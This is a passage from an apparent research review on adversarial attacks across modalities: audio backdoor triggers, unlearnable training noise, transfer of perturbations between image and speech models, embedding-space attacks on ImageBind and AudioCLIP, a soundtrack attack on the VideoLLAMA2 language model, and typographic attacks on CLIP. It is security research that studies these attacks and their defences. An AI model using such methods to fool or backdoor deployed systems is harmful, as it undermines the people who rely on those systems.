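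The trigger has to survive any processing before the network. A changed pixel reaches most image classifiers intact, but one changed audio sample may leave only a faint column in a spectrogram. This may be one reason the audio triggers last longer than a single sample.

Sahidullah and colleagues' fake-speech detectors relied completely on planted white noise, which suggests how strong an audio trigger could be. But the researchers added the noise to an entire class and kept the correct labels, while a backdoor attacker usually marks a small share of the data and gives it false labels. Their result therefore does not show how few recordings an attacker would need to alter.

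### Noise that makes data useless for training

A planted cue can also protect data. Someone who wants to publish pictures but stop others from training on them can add noise that is much easier to learn than the pictures. Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, choose the noise that makes the training loss as low as possible, the opposite of an adversarial example. In the class-wise version, every picture of a class receives the same noise. The calculation looks for network weights θ and noise patterns δ that together minimise

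Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ_{yᵢ}), yᵢ),

where δ_{yᵢ} is the noise for the class of picture i, and each pattern must stay small. *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the reasoning behind this: the lower the loss, the less there is left to learn.

This attack deliberately causes gradient starvation. Once the network can classify the training images confidently and correctly from the noise alone, very little gradient remains for learning what a bird looks like.

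Huang and colleagues added noise to every training picture of a bird in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes unchanged. When all the bird pictures shared one noise pattern (class-wise noise), the trained network misclassified almost all ordinary test birds. Giving each bird picture its own pattern also worked, but less well. The noise is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues because it predicts the label in training and is missing from ordinary pictures.

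A network that fails on clean bird pictures may have learned the noise, or the noise may have spoiled the pictures it trained on. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) tests more directly whether the network learned the noise. A ResNet18 trained on pictures with added noise could recognise the noise on a plain background. When the noise and the picture came from different classes, it followed the noise. This is the same kind of conflict as putting a waterbird on land, and the result is good evidence that the network relied on the noise.

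*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) found that a single pixel per picture can serve as the shortcut, and that adversarial training is less effective against it than against the original noise. The second result agrees with the experiments on sparse attacks, in which training against small changes everywhere gave little protection against large changes to a few pixels. The paper's explanation is that gradient descent always finds the solution with the smallest weights. That is well established for simple models but not for deep networks in general, and gradient starvation could produce the same preference.

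The evidence for audio is less direct. Kapoor and colleagues describe WaveFuzz, which makes a classifier perform worse by adding imperceptible perturbations to its training recordings while keeping the labels correct. In the fake-speech experiments, white noise also came to dominate a detector's decisions, although nobody had optimised the noise or tried to hide it. Both results suggest that the method would work on audio, but neither experiment tested class-wise noise designed to minimise the loss.

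A waveform is a time series, so the formula could also apply to recordings from heart monitors or motion sensors. Alignment would be a problem, because the noise would have to start at the same point in every recording or be recognisable wherever it started. In text, something like a word or phrase for each class would have to replace the noise. The word "never" already helps to identify contradictions in MNLI, although nobody planted it there deliberately.

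### When attacks transfer between image classifiers

Wang and colleagues also took the perturbations they had computed on ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks, as an attacker who can't see the target's weights would have to do. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that each network misclassified. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and GRA is a newer gradient method.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
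|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 70.9% | 46.3% |

Taking ten steps instead of one made the attack much stronger on ResNet-50 but weaker on every other network. The extra steps probably fit details of ResNet-50 that the other networks do not share. Momentum averages the direction over several steps, which removes some of those details. With the right method, attacks therefore often transfer between image classifiers, though less well between a convolutional network and a transformer.

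These percentages include pictures that a network would have misclassified without an attack. Such pictures probably account for most of the 40 to 50% rates that an adversarially trained network in the same comparison had under every gradient method listed. They may also account for some of the 7.5% for ViT.

### Why transfer looked so weak in speech recognition

In the first large tests on speech, by contrast, targeted attacks made on one model did not work on others. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *The Faults in our ASRs*, trained several copies of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, that differed only in their random starting weights. They chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them to make one copy output a chosen phrase, such as "open the door". They made 17,243 adversarial recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method and 239,968 with PGD. None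 made any other copy output the chosen phrase.

The attacks failed even between copies with the same starting weights. Graphics chips do not always do calculations in the same order, and the tiny differences that result were enough to make training produce different final weights.

This was a much harder test than the one for images, where any wrong label counted as a success. *The Faults in our ASRs* also includes an easier test, in which the target was the network's second most likely transcription. For "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With these targets, 6.5% of the fainter perturbations and 40% of the stronger ones transferred.

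Abdullah and colleagues later looked for the cause in a small recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies and measured how often an attack that produced a chosen digit on one copy also produced that digit on another. They then changed one part of the design at a time and repeated the test.

| Change to the recogniser or its task | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
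| Trainable layers instead of fixed audio features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent network | 88% |
| One label instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four words in a row instead of one | 4% |

Attacks seem to transfer poorly largely because they must get a whole sequence right. If each word transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), close to the 4% that Abdullah and colleagues observed. They also fed pictures of handwritten digits, flattened into long lists, into the same kind of recogniser. Only 19% of attacks on these pictures transferred, so the low rates are not due only to the input being sound.

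The 99% rate matters most for audio classifiers, which usually output one label for the whole recording. It was close to the rate of about 100% that Abdullah and colleagues found for image classifiers. But the five copies were small and shared a design and training data, and the attack had no fixed limit on loudness. Transfer between differently built classifiers could be much weaker. Kelly and Chockler's genre models had different designs and usually disagreed about the reduced clips, although that test did not involve an attack.

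### Newer speech models

Other studies from around the same time found attacks that did transfer. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the earlier perturbations were too specific to DeepSpeech. When its attack made the perturbations robust to noise, five of ten spoken commands transferred to other models. An attack in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) modifies the sound with signal processing instead of using a network's gradient. Recordings made to fool the most resistant system also fooled each of the other systems at least 42% of the time.

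Many newer speech recognisers first learn from recordings without transcripts (self-supervised learning). *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* both report that attacks designed to produce a chosen transcription transfer between such models.

In 2026, Xie and colleagues tested whether attacks meant only to cause errors transfer between speech models. They trained a network to generate perturbations for Wav2Vec2 and tested them on HuBERT, another self-supervised model. HuBERT's word error rate averaged 11.3% over twelve timings, compared with about 2% on clean speech. Perturbations made for HuBERT raised Wav2Vec2's rate to 8.4%, and a universal perturbation made for Wav2Vec2 raised HuBERT's to 8.5%.

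The perturbations made for Wav2Vec2 had almost no effect on Whisper, however, with an error rate of 4.4%, against about 4% on clean speech. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT both process the waveform with convolutions, while Whisper starts from a spectrogram. Whisper also produces its text differently and learned from far more transcribed speech, and the experiment does not show which of these differences protected it. Attacks computed on Whisper itself work very well, so it is not robust in general. Liao and colleagues found that most conventional attacks also transferred poorly from Whisper to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2.

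Perturbations transfer much better when the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model. Nafez and colleagues tested four public speech recognisers after fine-tuning on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. Perturbations computed only on the public versions raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%. This is a much easier case than transfer between independently trained models, because fine-tuning starts from the public model's weights, but it is realistic, since many organisations fine-tune a public model and keep the result private.

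Nafez and colleagues reduced the error rate under this attack to 27.8%, partly by training the private model on perturbations computed for the public one. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed for the private model itself, was less effective against these attacks. The first versions of their defence gave only limited protection against attackers who trained their own defended copy, so the researchers added perturbations based on both models.

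Networks that remove noise from speech seem harder to attack with perturbations computed on other networks. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested perturbations designed so that louder sounds would hide them from listeners. These generally did not transfer between architectures, or even between three versions of the same network. Perturbations computed on several similar networks transferred slightly better, but the speech remained intelligible. The strict limit on audibility may partly explain the poor transfer, since stronger perturbations transferred better in the DeepSpeech experiments.

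The early contrast between images and speech therefore came partly from comparing different tasks. Attacks transfer more easily when any error counts as success, when the perturbation can be stronger, and when the two models share weights or a similar design. Modality may still matter, but these experiments do not isolate its effect.

The table compares the methods by modality. A dash means only that none of the studies above reported a result. The studies did not test time series other than sound.

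| Method | Images | Audio | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one or a few coordinates | Shown | Shown for frequencies, mixed for samples | Shown for characters and words | — |
| Small gradient steps | Shown | Shown | Shown only after a rewrite as substitutions | Shown |
| Universal perturbation | Shown | Shown | Shown as an added phrase | — |
| Planted trigger | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
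| Class-wise training noise | Shown | Shown only for related methods | — | — |
| Transfer between models, any error | Shown, weaker between architectures | Shown for related models, weak for others | — | — |
| Transfer between models, chosen output | Shown | Shown for a small classifier, weak for many speech recognisers | — | — |

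## Whether one perturbation can cross from one modality to another

Crossing is the strictest sense of transfer: a single perturbation computed on images must also cause errors on sounds. Pixel changes can't be applied directly to a waveform, which has no pixel positions or colours. The 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 perturbation could be written out in a line and added to a recording, where they would last 0.19 seconds at 16,000 samples a second. But reading the image by rows would give a different sound from reading it by columns, and there is no reason to prefer either order. Crossing therefore needs a fixed conversion between images and sounds, or a representation that both share.

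### From spectrogram to waveform

A spectrogram turns a sound into something like a picture. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) used this in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* to transfer a perturbation from one network to another. They trained two music genre classifiers on GTZAN. One applied two-dimensional filters to spectrograms, as an image classifier does to pictures, and the other processed the waveform.

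The attack changed the spectrogram using the first network's gradients, either in one step or in several smaller ones. The researchers then turned the altered spectrogram back into sound and fed it to the waveform network, whose gradients they had not used.

Turning a spectrogram back into sound requires the phase of each wave, which the spectrogram leaves out. Koerich and colleagues saved the phases of the original recording and restored them after the attack. For unaltered clips, this reproduced the sound almost perfectly. Restoring the saved phases did not work for mel spectrograms, which merge the frequencies into 64 broad bands. A program had to estimate the phases instead, and even unaltered clips came back with noise equal to about 13% of the music's energy. The researchers therefore tested the waveform network only on sound from ordinary spectrograms.

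| Attack | Accuracy of spectrogram network | Accuracy of waveform network | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 78.3% | Over 90 dB |
| One step | 16.8% | 27.9% | 14.6 dB |
| Several steps | 9.9% | 33.4% | 20.2 dB |

The one-step attack must have changed the label of at least 64% of the clips that the waveform network had classified correctly. It did less damage than the longer attack to the spectrogram network but more to the waveform network. The same happened when attacks were transferred between image networks. With the music clips, however, the one-step perturbation was also louder, at about 3.5% of the music's energy compared with 1% for the longer attack, so loudness could explain the difference.

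Koerich and colleagues did not test random noise at the same levels, so it isn't clear how much of the drop depended on the pattern of the perturbation. The changes were also audible to the four people who compared original and altered clips over desktop speakers. On average they noticed a difference in every pair, although most described it as a small background noise.

This is a change of representation within audio. Both networks learned the same genres from the same music, and the attack started from a recording of the clip it was meant to change. A crossing from images would start with photographs. For example, an experimenter could find the stripes that most harm a photograph classifier, add them to spectrograms, and compare their effect with that of randomly chosen stripes. Koerich and colleagues show that such a perturbation could survive the conversion to sound, but they did not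 compute one from photographs.

### From pictures to video

Pictures and video are much easier to connect, since a video is a series of pictures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, used networks trained only on ImageNet photographs to attack classifiers of human actions. For each frame x, they looked for the change δ that solves

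minimise cos(g(x + δ), g(x)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16,

where g(x) is the list of numbers that a middle layer of the image network computes from the frame. The cosine is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack therefore pushes the network's description of the frame away from the original, and it doesn't need to know what action the video shows.

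The researchers altered each frame separately, put the frames back in order, and tested six action classifiers on the resulting videos. They used only videos that all six had classified correctly, one for each action in the collection.

On Kinetics-400, a video collection covering 400 actions, perturbations computed on the image network ResNet-101 changed 56 to 90% of the predictions, depending on the classifier, and 75% on average. Perturbations from three other image networks gave averages of 54 to 58%. Computing one perturbation on all four networks together raised the average to 77.9% on Kinetics-400 and to 65.7% on the smaller UCF-101 collection.

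There was no test with random noise here either, but an older attack on the features of ResNet-101, with the same limit of 16, changed only 41% of the Kinetics-400 predictions. This is good evidence that the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

Wei and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar features in the earlier layers of image and video networks. As the attack pushed the image network's features away from the original, a video network's features moved away too. All six video classifiers were built on ResNets, which may be why ResNet-101 was the best single source. The researchers trained the classifiers from scratch on video, so they did not inherit ResNet-101's weights.

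On Kinetics-400, perturbations computed on one video classifier transferred to other video classifiers better than perturbations computed on image networks did. The researchers suggest this is because classifying videos in this dataset depends more on movement, which a single frame cannot show.

This attack comes close to crossing modalities, because the image networks were not trained on video and the attack made no adjustments for the video classifiers. But pixels represent the same thing in a photograph and a video frame, so the perturbation needed no conversion. The attack also made its perturbation from the frames of the target video, rather than adding one made for a photograph to an unrelated video. The result extends what researchers knew about transfer between image classifiers, but gives little reason to expect transfer from images to audio.

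### Moving a picture or sound towards a target

Some models, such as ImageBind and AudioCLIP, represent pictures, sounds and text as vectors, or lists of numbers, in one shared space. A separate network for each modality, called an encoder, produces the vectors. Training brings the vectors of matching inputs closer together, so that those for a picture of a dog, the sound of barking and the word "dog" all point in similar directions. To classify a sound, the model compares the sound's vector with those of the possible labels and picks the closest. ImageBind can do this although its training data didn't pair sounds with text.

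Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered a picture or sound so that its vector moved towards a target in another modality. If x is the input, y the target, and E₁ and E₂ the encoders for their modalities, the attack solves

minimise 1 − cos(E₁(x + δ), E₂(y)),

with a limit on the largest change to any number in x. The researchers took 100 inputs from each collection, gave each a random text label as its target, and used projected gradient descent. The table shows how often the model then chose the target label.

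| Altered input | Largest change allowed | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | None | 0% | 1% |
| Picture | 1/255 | 93% | 90% |
| Picture | 16/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Sound | None | 1% | 0% |
| Sound | 0.005 | 13% | 93% |
| Sound | 0.05 | 100% | 99% |

The attack works so well partly because inputs with the same meaning are not very close together in the shared space. In ImageBind, the average cosine between an ImageNet picture and its correct label was 0.29, an angle of about 73 degrees. An attack limited to 16/255 raised the cosine with the wrong label to 0.96, or about 17 degrees. A slightly altered picture of a cat can therefore match the word "dog" far better than an ordinary picture of a dog does.

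The two columns for sound are not comparable, because the limit applies to a mel spectrogram for ImageBind and to the waveform for AudioCLIP. Playing the altered sound to ImageBind would also require converting the mel spectrogram back into a recording, and Koerich and colleagues found that conversion too inaccurate to use.

An attacker without the target model can still succeed using a closely related one. Image perturbations computed on a transformer version of OpenCLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, worked on ImageBind 100% of the time but on AudioCLIP only 1%. With a convolutional version of OpenCLIP, the rates were 0% and 88%. ImageBind's shared space comes from a transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP started from a convolutional one. Using both versions of OpenCLIP together gave 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. However, the AudioCLIP figures are for a partly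 trained copy that was still close to the original CLIP. Zhang and colleagues found that the perturbations did not transfer to the finished model.

Saving the altered pictures as JPEG files cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. When the attackers included an approximation of JPEG compression in their calculation, the rates rose to 88% and 94%.

### Choosing a target in the same modality

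Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, made the attack more effective by converting the target first. Their method, CrossFire, uses a generator to turn a text target such as "A huge tiger" into a picture, or into a sound if the attacker wants to alter a recording. It then solves

minimise ‖f(t) − f(x + δ)‖²,

where t is the converted target and f gives an input's vector, scaled to a length of 1. For vectors of this length, the squared distance is exactly 2(1 − cos), twice the quantity that Zhang and colleagues minimised. The main difference between the attacks is therefore the target.

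Dou and colleagues used the altered inputs to generate new pictures and text. With changes of up to 16/255 to ImageNet pictures, 98% of the generated pictures counted as tigers and 87% of the generated texts mentioned a tiger, compared with 51% and 47% for the older attack. With changes of up to 0.05 to recordings from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds, the rates were 94% and 86%, compared with 76% and 51% for the older attack.

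The CrossFire tests used only 100 files from each collection, and the target was almost always a tiger. A classifier with only ten labels, all animals, checked whether each generated picture showed a tiger. When the target was "A dog is playing ball", the success rate fell to 56% for pictures and 14% for texts, which had to mention both the dog and the ball to count. CrossFire can clearly change the main subject, but there is much weaker evidence that it can produce any scene the attacker wants.

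In both attacks, the target can come from another modality, but the perturbation stays in the modality of the input it changes. A shared space lets attackers use the same target and method for pictures and sounds, but the pixel changes that move a cat towards "dog" cannot be added to a recording. An attacker could measure how far and in which direction those changes moved the picture's vector, then look for a change to a recording that moves its vector in the same way. That would take a new search with the audio encoder and produce a second perturbation.

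### Changing answers about a video by altering its sound

A perturbation in one modality can also affect how a model answers questions about another. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked VideoLLAMA2, a language model that receives a video, its soundtrack and a written question. They changed only the soundtrack, using a universal perturbation. They added the same ten-second sound to every video, repeated as needed.

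The researchers trained perturbations with six objectives, and one with all six combined. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong on three sets of questions: AVQA, about everyday scenes; Music-AVQA, about musical performances; and AVSD, where the task is to describe a video. The researchers trained all the perturbations on AVQA. The last column compares the energy of the original sound with that of the added sound, and is negative when the added sound is stronger.

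| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Original against added sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3% | 10.7% | 50.4% | −11.5 dB |
| Change the audio encoder's output | 89.1% | 12.9% | 57.0% | −1.8 dB |
| Draw attention away from the picture | 18.7% | 7.9% | 49.3% | −1.0 dB |
| Draw attention to the sound | 56.2% | 9.8% | 43.9% | 0.3 dB |
| Scramble attention | 17.2% | 9.8% | 45.7% | 0.1 dB |
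| Change the internal states | 15.1% | 10.3% | 41.5% | 0.6 dB |
| All combined | 96.0% | 13.8% | 59.5% | −6.2 dB |

These perturbations are very loud. In the combined attack, the added sound had about four times the energy of the original, whereas attacks on speech recognisers often add less than 1%. Even the quietest attack added nearly as much energy as the soundtrack already had, though Hussain and colleagues describe some of the attacks as having low perceptual distortion.

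The pattern of the combined perturbation must have mattered a great deal on AVQA, because loudness alone does not explain the results. The first objective in the table produced the loudest sound, about fourteen times as strong as the original, but changed only 10.3% of the answers.

It is harder to tell whether the altered sound interfered with the model's use of the picture. Many AVQA questions require both sound and vision, so losing the soundtrack could be enough to cause errors. Replacing the soundtrack with silence would be a useful control. But the combined attack reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 95.6% to 3.9%, probably well below chance, so the model evidently did worse than it would have by ignoring the sound. Its attention scores support this, since the average score for the sound roughly tripled while the score for the picture fell only slightly.

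The AVSD results are less convincing. Even objectives that had little effect on the other collections changed more than 40% of the answers. Another language model was used to rate each description as correct or incorrect, and small differences in wording might have changed its ratings. Comparing several descriptions of the same unaltered video would show how often this happens.

The perturbations worked best on the kind of sound they were trained on. One trained on AVQA to change the encoder's output changed 89.1% of answers on AVQA but 12.9% on Music-AVQA. One trained on Music-AVQA changed 89.1% of answers on Music-AVQA and 2.3% on AVQA.

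Hussain and colleagues also report that the perturbations did not transfer well to other architectures. A perturbation trained on VideoLLAMA2 changed 4.6% of Qwen 2.5 Omni's answers and 3.6% of Qwen 3 Omni's. However, it was trained with the first objective in the table and changed only 10.3% of VideoLLAMA2's own answers, so it had little effect to transfer. A stronger perturbation changed the output of other audio encoders less than that of VideoLLAMA2's encoder, but the researchers did not report whether it changed the other models' answers.

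However, the perturbation aimed at VideoLLAMA2's encoder raised the word error rate of Whisper, a speech recogniser, by 96 percentage points. Hussain and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of distortion, but the combined perturbation was louder and raised the rate by only 49 points. Another perturbation, nearly as loud as the one aimed at the encoder, raised it by 10 points. Something about the encoder perturbation besides its loudness seems to have carried over to a very different model, so the evidence that these attacks are specific to one architecture is mixed.

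The perturbation remained a sound. The errors spread to answers about a video because the model combined the sound with its other inputs.

### Written and spoken words

A misleading word can fool a classifier without any calculation of gradients. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that some individual units in CLIP respond to a concept in several forms. OpenAI's shorter account, *multimodal neurons*, describes a unit that responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this unit. They call this a typographic attack and say it needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

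*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

Writing can also correct CLIP's mistakes. In *Pixels still beat text*, a blog post with a similar test on CIFAR-10, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100% when each picture had a handwritten sticker with the name of its true class. CLIP evidently classified pictures by the sticker, even those it would otherwise have misclassified.

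This is cue reliance, but the cue is not entirely spurious. A picture of an apple with a note saying "iPod" contains the word, and reading text in pictures helps a model match them with captions. The mistake is partly due to the available labels, since CLIP makes it less often when one of them describes an apple with a note on it.

*SCAM* (2025), a newer test, isolates the effect of a misleading word by comparing three versions of each photograph: one with the word on a real note, one with the word removed, and one with the word added digitally. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, the misleading words in *SCAM* lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models that combine vision and language. Digital words had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so cheaper experiments with edited pictures are probably a fair guide to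 what a real note would do.

*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) tries to locate the parts of CLIP that process written words, in order to build a defence. The study put the name of a random class at a random place on each picture and trained probes on CLIP's layers. As with the probes of fake-speech detectors, finding information about the word in a layer does not prove that the model uses it there.

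The audio counterpart is to say the misleading word aloud. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) extends typographic attacks to models that process both sound and vision. A good test would add a spoken "iPod" to the soundtrack of a video of an apple and compare its effect with that of an unrelated word spoken in the same voice and at the same volume. If the model answered "iPod" only when that word was spoken, the cause would be the word's meaning, since both versions would include the extra voice.

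Of the attacks described here, misleading words are probably the easiest to move from pictures to sound. A person or a text-to-speech program can read the written word aloud, and this fixed conversion needs no access to the model. The exact pixels and samples hardly matter as long as the model recognises the word. The attack therefore works only on models that have learned to connect words with the things they name. A genre classifier trained only on music would not have learned to label a blues recording "jazz" because someone says "jazz" over it.

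The written and spoken versions of "iPod" share a meaning, but their image and audio data have no numbers in common. People can also notice them easily, unlike the faint stripes and tones of other attacks. If both misled a model, that would show that one misleading message can work in two modalities, which is a weaker result than a pattern of pixel changes causing errors in audio classification.
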